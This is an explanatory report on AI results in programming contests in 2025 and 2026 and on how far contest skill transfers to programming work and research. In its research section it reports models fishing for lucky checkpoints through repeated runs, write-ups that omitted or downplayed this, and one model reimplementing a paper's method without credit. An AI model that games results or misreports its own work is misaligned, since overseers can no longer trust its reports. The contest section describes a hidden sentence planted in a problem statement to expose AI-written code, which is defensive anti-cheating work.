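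| IOI 2026, August 2026 | NVIDIA 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 | Model trained for contests, with a harness | Live, under the human contestants' time and submission limits |

### From sixth place to a perfect score

Five school pupils beat OpenAI's system at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reported that the system entered an online track with the same five-hour limit and cap of 50 submissions as the humans. According to OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu, it finished ahead of the other 325 human contestants and every other AI entrant.

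At the 2024 IOI, OpenAI entered a model trained specially for the contest, which narrowly missed a bronze medal and placed in the 49th percentile. In 2025 OpenAI used a group of general reasoning models instead and reached the 98th percentile, so the improvement did not come from training for the IOI.

At the ICPC World Finals that September, OpenAI's entry solved all twelve problems. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved eleven, according to AiNews' *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*. Google's entry solved ten in a combined 677 minutes, which Google DeepMind (2025) said would have placed it second among the university teams. The total is longer than the five-hour contest because the ICPC adds up the times at which a team solved each problem.

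Without the experimental model, which solved only the last problem, GPT-5 would have tied with St. Petersburg on problems solved. Google's ranking implies that no other human team solved more than ten, so GPT-5 would have come first or second, depending on its times.

GPT-5 probably solved problem C, which no human team solved, although The Decoder's account suggests that C was the problem it missed. A competitor on jonathanirvings's Codeforces blog mentioned OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 had solved C. St. Petersburg, the human champions, missed only C, so if OpenAI's claim is right, they solved the problem for which OpenAI needed its experimental model and nine submissions.

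There has been no ICPC final since. Dubai planned to host the next one from 15 to 20 November 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*, but ICPC now lists it for 4 to 9 April 2027.

### What the ICPC oversaw

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), OpenAI said its system received the ICPC problems as the standard PDF and sent its programs directly to an official judge, who evaluated them in parallel with the human entries. VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Google took part under ICPC rules and supervision, though their models technically did not compete alongside the human teams.

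Competitors on jonathanirvings's blog disagreed about how much this supervision had covered. One commenter objected to a description of OpenAI's team as "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". OpenAI had used a special test environment for AI, while Google had entered what the commenter considered basically a mirror of the final. The commenter suspected that OpenAI had arranged better conditions for itself to outshine Google.

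Readers of the press releases disagreed about which company had used more human help. One thought that people at Google DeepMind had used Gemini to solve ten problems, while OpenAI's system had been completely automatic. Another concluded the opposite.

The official judge can verify when a program arrived and whether it passed the hidden tests, so OpenAI's score of twelve does not depend on OpenAI's own account. But the judge cannot determine from a program how many computers helped to write it, or whether a person chose it from several candidates. The ICPC's involvement is therefore good evidence for the score but little evidence that the competitors had equal resources.

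Another commenter wondered whether an AI could cheat by submitting a huge number of programs and using the verdicts to work out the hidden tests. Someone pointed out in reply that OpenAI's entry made 20 submissions for twelve problems and Google's made 17 for ten. The ICPC's verdict also does not show which test a program failed.

The limited information in the verdicts supports the reply. If a failed program can receive one of three verdicts, such as "wrong answer", "time limit exceeded" or "run-time error", the eight failures on OpenAI's last problem could distinguish at most 3⁸ = 6,561 cases, which is far too few to reconstruct a set of large test files.

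A few commenters doubted that the experimental model existed. One found it absurd that OpenAI's entry had solved the very hard problem C before some easier ones. Someone else suggested that OpenAI had run a separate copy on each problem, so a hard problem could easily be finished before an easy one, which would also explain why the submissions came so close together. OpenAI published its programs, so anyone can check that they work, but no one can tell from the code which model wrote it.

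### A live win against 804 people

Sakana AI disclosed more about the resources behind its win in AHC058. Its agent, ALE-Agent, entered the contest live and made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro in four hours, or about 20 a minute. The total cost was about $1,300. Both models were available to other developers, so Sakana AI's own contribution was the harness.

The contest problem was about growing a business in which some machines produced apples and others built those machines. Contestants had to write a program that decided which machines to upgrade over 500 steps. Early on, it can be better to upgrade a machine that builds other machines, even though it produces no apples itself. A greedy program, which always picks the upgrade that looks best at the moment, may miss this. ALE-Agent's program avoided this problem by assigning machines a value, called "virtual power", before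 they were running.

Simulated annealing could then improve the plan, but small changes rarely turn one investment strategy into another. Moving one upgrade to a different kind of machine usually makes the plan worse, because that machine is useful only if many other upgrades support it. AtCoder's Yoichi Iwata explained that ALE-Agent and the runner-up, yosupo, both got around this by changing large parts of the plan at once. ALE-Agent rebuilt those parts with several greedy methods, and Iwata thought this had given it the advantage.

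Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for LLMs because a good greedy method requires insight from experiments, and was "stunned" by the result. The logs showed that ALE-Agent had tried a vast number of promising variations and found a clever form of simulated annealing that Nochide had not anticipated. They contained no sign of the insight Nochide had in mind, and humans still did better on the greedy part.

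ALE-Agent beat at least one strong opponent in this online contest. The runner-up, yosupo, qualified for the 2026 Heuristic final in Tokyo and stayed level with ALE-Agent for part of the contest. ALE-Agent made its first submission only after two hours, went straight into first place, and led from about two and a half hours until the end.

It was also ALE-Agent's first win after many AHCs. Sakana AI calculated a rating of 2592 from all its results, which would have put it 66th among active users. At the end of 2025, one of the best-known AI agents for these contests could beat everyone in a single contest, but dozens of people had better records over many contests. The OpenAI system performed much better seven months later, when it won the Heuristic final by a wide margin.

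### The IOI result a month after Tokyo

The Decoder had expected OpenAI to compete next at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) in August 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a score from it, but NVIDIA reported that its system scored 535.4 points. That was 37.1 more than Xu Qiwen of China, the best of nearly 400 contestants according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

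Ginsburg's group at NVIDIA ran the system during the official contest, before the problems were public. It followed the human contestants' schedule of two five-hour sessions with three problems each. The system could run code but had no internet access. It could submit up to 50 times per problem, at most once a minute. The group reported using the same submission platform as the contestants.

NVIDIA's system was much more specialized than OpenAI's 2025 entries. NVIDIA had collected 22,000 programming problems for training and used the IOI 2025 problems to tune the system for the next contest. For the live run, NVIDIA trained a very large model on solutions written by GLM-5.2, another AI model. The harness used GenCorrect, with 1,000 candidate programs per problem in the last round instead of the usual 200.

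NVIDIA stored the model's numbers with less precision so that it could make more attempts. Each chip then produced text 3.7 times as fast, but the average score of a single attempt on the IOI 2025 problems fell from 59.4% to 52.8%.

Trading some accuracy per attempt for speed helps a system that can choose among many programs. Suppose the slower model has a 1% chance of solving a subtask in one attempt and has time for 100 attempts. It then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the faster model has only a 0.89% chance per attempt but has time for 370 attempts, its chance is 96%. A human contestant could not make the same trade, because they may have time to write only one or two complete solutions.

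Even without NVIDIA's special preparations, the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72 points in later runs on the same problems, which also beats Xu's score. The preparations may have added about 14 points, but scores varied by more than that from run to run.

### Several systems that were "first"

Companies and news outlets have called several of these results the first of their kind. Most of these claims don't conflict, because they concern different contests.

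| Date | Claimed first | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | First top-three finish by an AI in a premier coding or mathematics contest | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | First AI win over the best student programmers at the ICPC | TechRepublic |
| December 2025 | First known win by an AI agent in a major optimization programming contest in real time | Sakana AI |
| August 2026 | First AI to outscore the best human on any IOI problem set | Ginsburg's group |

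OpenAI's perfect ICPC score was probably the first AI win over all the humans in a major programming contest. One commenter on jonathanirvings's blog called it the first at the time, noting that one human had finished ahead of AI at the AtCoder Heuristic final and five had at the IOI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest* (2025) credited both companies with outperforming the students, but only OpenAI's entry beat the winning team, while Google's would have come second.

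In 2015 a team from ITMO University in St. Petersburg, which included Gennady Korotkevich, solved all 13 problems in the ICPC final. AiNews called solving all twelve problems in the 2025 final a feat that no human team had ever accomplished, which is true of that year's problems but not of perfect scores in ICPC finals generally.

Sakana AI's claim is also consistent with the earlier results, because OpenAI's entry had come second in the Heuristic final and the ICPC is not an optimization contest. Ginsburg's group sensibly qualified its claim with "to our knowledge", since the claim covers every IOI problem set, including old ones that anyone can test a model on privately.

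The match in Tokyo differed from the other contests in who competed. Only pupils and students can enter the IOI and the ICPC, whereas the AWTF finalists included former winners of both. AHC058 was also open to everyone, but it was a four-hour online contest rather than a final for the year's best competitors.

### How far public models share the lead

By October 2026, people no longer needed a special system to beat the best human score at the IOI. *IOI* (2026), a ranking by the AI testing company Vals AI, covers 18 problems from three years of the contest, including 2026. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100%.

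Vals AI ran the models in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding program, with no internet access. The models could write and run their own tests but, unlike human contestants, could not submit a program to learn its score before finalizing it. This makes the perfect scores more impressive, since NVIDIA's system had up to 50 scored submissions for each problem.

Vals AI averages each model's scores over the three years. Even without the separate figures, the average gives a minimum for 2026, because no model can score more than 100% in either of the other years. If a model's average is M per cent, its 2026 score must be at least

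3M − 200 per cent

For GPT-6.1 Sol, with an average of 96.89%, this is 90.67%, or 544 of the 600 points.

| Model | Three-year average | Minimum score on IOI 2026 | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 600 | $5.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 600 | $6.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.89% | 544 | $1.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.06% | 511 | $4.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.17% | 441 | $7.98 |

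The first four must all have beaten Xu's 498.27 points. GPT-5.6 Sol may have too, but its average is not enough to tell. At these average prices, a full set of six problems costs about $32 with Gemini 4 Argon and under $8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Only two months earlier, NVIDIA had used up to 760 chips at once for its live run.

These tests are weaker evidence than a live result in one respect, because they took place after the contest, when the problems and their solutions were already public. However, Vals AI says that the 2026 problems came out after the models' training, and the models could not look up solutions during the test. The two leading models averaged 24 and 32 minutes per problem, well within the five hours that human contestants have for three problems.

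Some public models do not share this lead. On the same ranking, Grok 4.7 averaged 57.72% and Mistral Large 4 Preview 45.28%, both below the 361.12 points, or roughly 60%, required for a gold medal in 2026.

Smaller models that anyone can download have reached gold-medal level on older problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) introduced a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and reported gold-medal results on the 2025 IOI and ICPC problems. NVIDIA had specialized the model through further training. A gold medal is also much easier to win than first place.

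The November 2026 Codeforces test by 网易 gives some idea of how public models do on harder problems under time pressure. Besides the game problem that only one contestant had solved, the testers gave three models a problem about long strings of letters. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon each returned a program within ten minutes, and all three passed the testers' own checks. In the contest, where people also had six other problems, the fastest contestant took over 32 minutes to solve this one, and 58 had solved it by the end.

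None of this shows whether a public model with an ordinary harness could have won in Tokyo. The OpenAI system's model was comparable to GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol can do very well on IOI problems without special software. But the IOI gives partial points, while AtCoder gives none for an almost correct program. Problems D and E also took the OpenAI system hours, even with its harness.

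## Does winning contests mean being able to do a programmer's work?

A contestant who reads "count the pairs that add up to a target" knows exactly what the program has to do. In a company, the same task might begin with an accountant complaining that customers keep paying one invoice in two transfers, and that matching them by hand takes up every Friday. Turning this complaint into a useful program involves a lot that a contest leaves out:

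- Someone has to decide what to build. A program that matches transfers might help, but so might a line on the invoice asking customers to pay in one go.
- The request has gaps. The accountant hasn't mentioned bank fees, refunds or customers who pay in three parts, and may not have thought of them.
- The payments sit in a system that other people wrote over many years, and the new program must not break it. A contestant starts with an empty file.
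- Somebody will have to change the program when the bank changes its file format, so the code must be readable.
- The accountant, the auditor and the people who run the payment system may want different things.
- No judge returns a verdict. If the program matches the wrong transfers, the company may first hear about it from an angry customer.

The missing verdict is especially important for AI, because it determines how reliable a system must be before it saves anyone time. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an AI completes it with probability p, and a person needs c hours to check the result. If the AI fails, the person does the task after all. On average this takes c + (1 − p)T hours, which is less than T only when

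c < p · T

In a contest the judge checks each attempt, so checking takes the system practically no effort, and it can win even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. At work, reading a program closely enough to trust it can take longer than writing it.

### Algorithm research

The work most similar to the Algorithm Division is algorithms research, which looks for faster ways to solve exactly defined problems. A famous example is finding the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose four villages need a power grid, and the possible lines cost 1 (A–B), 2 (B–C), 3 (A–C) and 4 (C–D). A simple method is to take the lines from cheapest to most expensive and build each one unless its two villages are already connected. The resulting grid includes A–B, B–C and C–D but not A–C, for a total cost of 7.

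Sorting m lines by cost takes about m log m steps, and researchers spent decades looking for a method that needs only a fixed number of steps per line. *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* describes their progress by the early 2000s. Karger, Klein and Tarjan had found such a method, but it used random choices. Chazelle's method used none and took m · α(m, n) steps for n points, where α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network a computer could store. Pettie and Ramachandran had a method that was provably as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but nobody knew how fast that was. Nobody knew either whether a method that only compares costs could take a fixed number of steps per line without random choices.

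In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, they credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. If their algorithm only compares costs, as the old question required, then Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm, which is as fast as possible, must also be linear. Researchers would then have had a linear method for over twenty years without being able to prove it was linear.

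The work on spanning trees was in one respect harder than anything in Tokyo, because nobody could assure GPT-6.2 Astra that a solution existed. Finalists know that a contest problem has a solution because the problem writer has one, and the input limits give them an idea of how fast it must be.

The spanning-tree result also had no automatic judge, so three specialists had to check the argument. Software can now do part of that checking. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another AI-assisted paper, cites the spanning-tree result and comes with files for Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. This check is similar to a contest verdict but stricter, because a proof covers every possible input, not just those in a set of hidden tests.

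Little of this affects a programmer's daily work. Because α is so small in practice, a program that plans real power grids would gain almost nothing from the new algorithm. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, looked at more practical progress in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, before the autumn's results. It compared seven records of algorithmic efficiency, including text compression and the chess program Stockfish, and found no clear acceleration in any, although AI had contributed to two.

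### Performance engineering

ISUCON is a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to speed up a slow web service. In 2026 the service was a photo-sharing site with users in Asia, Europe and America. All regions shared one database in Asia, and a router delayed messages between regions by 100 milliseconds. A request from Europe that made five database queries in a row was therefore delayed by at least half a second.

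Slow responses also reduced the number of new users. In the simulation that produced the score, a user served within 0.25 seconds invited two friends for the next day. That number fell to 1.5 at one second and zero at two seconds. If every user kept inviting friends at these rates and nothing else limited growth, 100 users would become 8,100 by the fifth day at 0.25 seconds and about 3,900 at one second, but would remain at 100 at two seconds.

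ISUCON's organizers allowed any use of AI. In *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, whywaita (2026), one of the problem's writers, recalls the organizers' worry that the contest would come down to who spent the most on coding agents. Many people had reported that agents could quickly beat the winning scores on old problems. So the writers hid important clues outside the source code, in server logs and in the delays between regions, so that contestants would have to judge what to fix first. They left out one classic beginner's flaw, partly because an AI would repair it instantly.

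The winner of ISUCON2026, out of 856 registered teams, was an engineer called kawasy, who left a harness built around Anthropic's Claude Code to work for all eight hours without help. laiso (2026) reported in *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* that the winning design dropped the database and kept the data in memory on every server, while one server put all changes in order and wrote them to a file. It also calculated in advance part of what the servers needed to verify image signatures. The problem's writers had expected the best solution to keep the data in memory within each region.

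ISUCON is much closer to a programmer's job than the AWTF is. The harness had to find out what was wrong with an existing service spread over several machines, and the rules left room for questions. Agents apparently wrote some teams' enquiries to the organizers. One team sent three within about eight minutes, all opening in a similar way.

But kawasy, a former chief technology officer of the Japanese company Wantedly, had spent more than three months preparing the harness. The work included testing it on old ISUCON problems and new practice problems, and building a tool to decide when further benchmark runs were no longer worth the risk. laiso considers this preparation the essence of the win. The AI did the tuning on the day, but a skilled engineer had already done much of the thinking about how to tune and how to tell whether a change had helped.

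Checking was also quick, as a benchmark run took about a minute. The 662 teams that completed at least one averaged roughly 57 runs each. laiso thinks such clear scoring suits AI, but is unsure whether the same approach would work for ordinary applications. At ISUCON, the replacement for the database only had to last the day. A company would have to maintain it for years, and might find that its accounts department had been using the old database for monthly reports.

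### Daily work

AI models had also done well on longer software tasks before the match in Tokyo. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol led on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which scores agents on real command-line work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reported that AI systems completed programming tasks that would take a person a week on MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI, but did not complete the hardest ones. On both benchmarks, someone other than the AI still chose the tasks and defined success.

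For tasks that people need done anyway, there are figures from inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gave the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
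|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase. Still, the increase is large enough to change which tasks are worth delegating. By the formula above, giving an agent a three-hour task in March saved time only if checking took less than about 41 minutes. In October the limit was 83 minutes.

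An agent that succeeds 46% of the time is much less useful without supervision. If a project consists of five such tasks, each depending on the one before, the agent has about a 2% chance (0.46⁵) of completing all five.

Success also depended on the kind of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. If contest skill mattered most, one would expect the opposite, because serving code is serious programming in which speed matters, while monitoring a training run hardly resembles a contest problem. Agents may have done worse on the serving tasks simply because those tasks were longer. But serving code also has to work inside a large existing system, which contest code never does.

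The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed had come from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an ordinary software company, further from the AI industry, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting.

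| | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer doubled, but other changes at the company could have contributed. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods gave average gains from adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

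The gain was much larger in newer code. In projects started since 2022, developers who adopted AI produced 44% more pull requests. In older projects they produced 12% more, which may have been chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason. But contest entries are written from scratch, so this is one more sign that winning contests is weak evidence of being able to work on an older program.

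Earlier studies had similar results. He et al. cite controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI, but also a large field study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when using it. The developers in the field study had older tools, so the slowdown may no longer apply.

As output grew, code review became a bottleneck. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the company coped mainly by having AI review the code. Developers did not revert a larger share of changes, but reverts are a crude measure of quality, and the study did not measure how useful the additional code was.

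According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan report, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, shows how both figures can be true. Suppose coding takes up a share f of the work on a release, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The time per release falls to

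(1 − f) + f / 2.8

of what it was. For releases to rise by 30%, this must equal 1 / 1.3, which gives f ≈ 36%. Under these assumptions, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only about 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain. The real share surely varies between projects, and some of the extra activity may have been code that nobody needed. But a contest consists almost entirely of the part that AI speeds up.

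Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% by the standards Epoch applies to human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In an earlier attempt by an Epoch researcher, AI had failed every task. Perhaps few of the tasks resemble programming, but they required models to gather context and use tools, which programmers have to do all the time.

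### Open-ended research

Research into new AI methods is even less like a contest, because the researcher has to choose what to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way to train a language model. A recent paper by human researchers had introduced such a technique, called SDPO, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen the paper. Each had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments (one GPU-hour is an hour on one graphics chip). Epoch AI then compared their results with SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method.

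GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that improvement on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably. After adjusting for the slowdown, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. It judged that even this gain seemed to come from copying methods Sol already knew. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical experiments until random variation gave them a better score. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, and results typically vary by one point from run to run. The best of ten runs will then score about 51.5, although nothing has improved. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out.

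Trying again and keeping the best attempt is what a contest harness does. This works in contests because a program that passes the hidden tests almost certainly solves the problem, no matter how many other attempts failed. In research, the best attempt may just have been lucky, and someone has to repeat the experiments to find out. The misleading write-ups made the results even harder to check.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partially reimplementing SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. So the difficulty was partly in implementing an idea, which ought to be closer to a contest model's strengths than coming up with one.

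This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the Tokyo win carries over to other work. A model that OpenAI called comparable to GPT-5.6 beat every finalist, while GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of what one human research paper had achieved. But this is only one research problem, and Sol did not have the harness used in Tokyo. The result agrees with the project by Kapoor and colleagues, in which reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

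An AI that cannot complete a research project alone may still make researchers faster. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

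METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. OpenAI's figures also give some reason for caution. Grendel1209 (2026) noted in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that code per contributor at OpenAI had risen about eightfold while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Researchers may be running better experiments, but this difference looks a lot like the gap that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found between code and releases.

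### Which conclusions the match supports

The result carries over best to tasks that already resemble contest problems. For example, a delivery company that wants shorter van routes can measure every plan in kilometres, and a system that won the Heuristic Division will probably write a better route planner than the company's own programmers. Someone still has to tell it that drivers need breaks and that one customer refuses deliveries before ten. Once the company has written down these rules and can automatically check plans against them, there is little reason to expect the AI to do much worse than it did in Tokyo.

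A system that can solve problem E is not necessarily good at ordinary programming. In people, contest skill is a fairly reliable sign of ability at work, because a person who reaches an AWTF final has also spent years among other people, asking what they meant and noticing when they were unhappy with an answer, and brings all of that to a job. A model can be just as good at contests without the rest. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100% on the olympiad problems in Vals AI's ranking but 65% on Epoch AI's office tasks, though the two percentages measure different things.

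The narrowness of contests also does not show that programmers' work is out of AI's reach, and much of the evidence from outside contests is favourable to AI. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, The Rundown AI reported. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Even if the true figure were half as high, it would be a big change in six months, in work far less tidy than a contest.

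Contest results and success at work have both risen quickly, but that does not show that one predicts the other, because nearly everything about AI models has improved since 2025. A better test would rank perhaps ten models, released within a few months of each other, on new contest problems and separately on new tasks from real companies. If the two rankings largely agreed, a contest win would be useful information for an employer. The test would have to be hard enough to separate the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

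### Skill and jobs

The number of programmers who will have jobs depends on how much software employers want, which the match in Tokyo didn't measure, as well as on whether AI can do a programmer's work. An employer needs roughly as many programmers as the amount of software it wants divided by the output of each. If each programmer's output rises by 46%, the main estimate of He and colleagues, a company that had 100 programmers needs 68 to produce the same amount of software as before. It needs all 100 if it wants 46% more software, and 137 if cheaper software leads it to want twice as much.

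Cost also matters. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. The company that He and colleagues studied spent far less on Claude Code, about $856 per developer in April 2026, although that was 20 times as much as nine months earlier. Whether an employer replaces its staff with AI or gives them AI to use depends partly on which of these figures is closer to its own spending.

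In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team to keep the best coding agents. This suggests some people who work with agents every day consider them more valuable than many of their colleagues. But the question was hypothetical, and researchers at an AI company aren't typical employers.

At the company studied by He and colleagues, where AI came to write most of the code, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number per active developer roughly doubled. The number of people contributing code must therefore have grown by about half. Some of the new contributors may have been managers who had seldom written code before, so this doesn't prove that the company hired more programmers.

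## Do programming contests among humans keep their purpose?

In an article from around 2019, AtCoder's founder and president, Naohiro Takahashi, described a poll that asked the site's users why they took part. Many hoped to improve their skills, but a significant number chose "because interesting contests are held". Companies also used the contests to find programmers to hire, and AI developers have since begun using them to test their models.

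The match in Tokyo did little direct harm to the first three purposes. The OpenAI system competed openly, and no human lost a place in the championship to it. Contestants who secretly use similar models at home do more damage, because they lower the rankings of honest contestants.

### Why online contests can't keep AI out

At an onsite final, the organizers can provide the computers, control the network and see whether anyone is holding a phone. In an online contest, they see little more than the submitted programs.

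A contestant solving the painting machines problem at home needs only one hint, which is to fix k and count the orders in which the first k machines are enough. They could get it from an AI on their phone, then work out the formula and type the program themselves. Nothing in the program would show where the idea came from. A commenter on chenhongrui's Codeforces blog thought only in-person contests could prevent this.

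People who let AI write their code are easier to catch. One problem in an AtCoder Beginner Contest in April 2026 contained a hidden sentence telling any AI to use the variable name "votqi" and not to explain it. The user who found the sentence, xhsy20231024 (2026), asked readers of *Atcoder's way to prevent generative AI* to remind their friends to delete it after copying a problem. *The most annoying user of Codeforces in Tajikistan* (d1nOzavr1k, 2026) describes how Codeforces problem setters used the same trick and blocked everyone whose code matched.

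Organizers can also look for people who do suspiciously well. Suppose 200 of 10,000 contestants cheat, and a statistical check flags 80% of them but also 1% of the honest ones. It flags 160 cheaters and 98 honest people, so more than a third of the suspects are innocent, and somebody has to examine each case. In *Enough Is Enough*, vn4k (2026) complained that Codeforces relies heavily on users to do this work unpaid.

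Codeforces limits the use of AI to solve problems in rated rounds, even for unofficial participants, but lets them use it to translate the text. Users doubt that the rule works. A commenter on _ahat's blog counted 22 entries from a database of cheaters among the top 200 of one round in 2025. After a top-division round, DNR wrote that AI had solved at least seven of its problems, enough for a fast cheater to finish in the top four. DNR also wrote that AI cheaters had beaten Gennady Korotkevich in the two latest top-division rounds. These are users' own tallies, which may include innocent people and must miss some cheaters.

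The World Tour Finals are held onsite, but contestants qualify through online contests. If an undetected cheater comes first in an AGC, the real winner gets 25 fewer qualifying points. Only 22 points separated seventh place from eleventh in the table for the 2026 Algorithm final. A cheater who qualified this way would probably do badly in Tokyo, but would still have taken another contestant's place.

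### How AtCoder came to ban AI

AtCoder used to rely on the difficulty of its hardest contests, the AtCoder Grand Contests, to protect them from AI. It banned AI in its beginner contests and then, in stages, in the intermediate AtCoder Regular Contests, as models became able to solve more of the problems. The Grand Contests had no such rule until the autumn of 2025.

Then an AI solved problem C of AGC 073, a qualifying contest for the 2026 finals. The problem was worth 1,400 of the contest's 4,800 points. maroonrk (2025), who runs the AGCs, apologized the same day. GPT-5 Pro had not solved the problems when maroonrk tried them on it up to the query limit. As far as maroonrk knew, only AIs on paid plans could solve C, so contestants who paid for AI had an advantage.

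The contest's rules had allowed AI, and maroonrk did not want to change them afterwards. The results therefore counted towards the 2026 finals, and maroonrk planned extra AGCs to dilute their effect. A finalist could have qualified because of AI without breaking the rules, but nothing suggests that any did.

AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement* (2025) extended the ban to the AGCs that October. The ban covers even code completion, in which an editor suggests the next lines as the programmer types, because a suggestion may contain a better idea than the programmer's own. Contestants may use AI to translate a problem, but only with AtCoder's prescribed prompt.

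AtCoder's full rules (2025) still allow contestants to use the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A contestant who has found the first few answers to the painting machines problem may look the numbers up there but may not ask ChatGPT what comes next. AtCoder relies largely on contestants' honesty to enforce the rules, though it has threatened to block groups of offenders from contests and to take legal action.

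### Two divisions for the long Heuristic Contests

AtCoder was more welcoming to AI in its Heuristic Contests (AHC). Its *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* called AI a tool that supports human creativity, and prohibited only what amounts to using a harness.

That line became hard to draw in 2026. AtCoder found that some ordinary chat services, given a standard prompt, may write a program, run it on test cases, improve it and repeat. The rules banned such loops, but a contestant could start one unknowingly just by asking for help. AtCoder first planned to ban AI in short contests and allow standard chat services in long ones, including their test runs, since users cannot easily tell what a service does internally. On 30 July it withdrew the plan for long contests and opened a survey about splitting them in two.

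The ban for short contests took effect on 29 August with AHC070. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) gives two main reasons. Models can now devise approaches, write the code and improve it from the problem statement alone, so results depend less on the contestant's own reasoning. More expensive plans also offer better models and more attempts, so contestants could buy an advantage.

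| Contest | Generative AI |
|---|---|
| Beginner, Regular and Grand Contests | Banned, including code completion |
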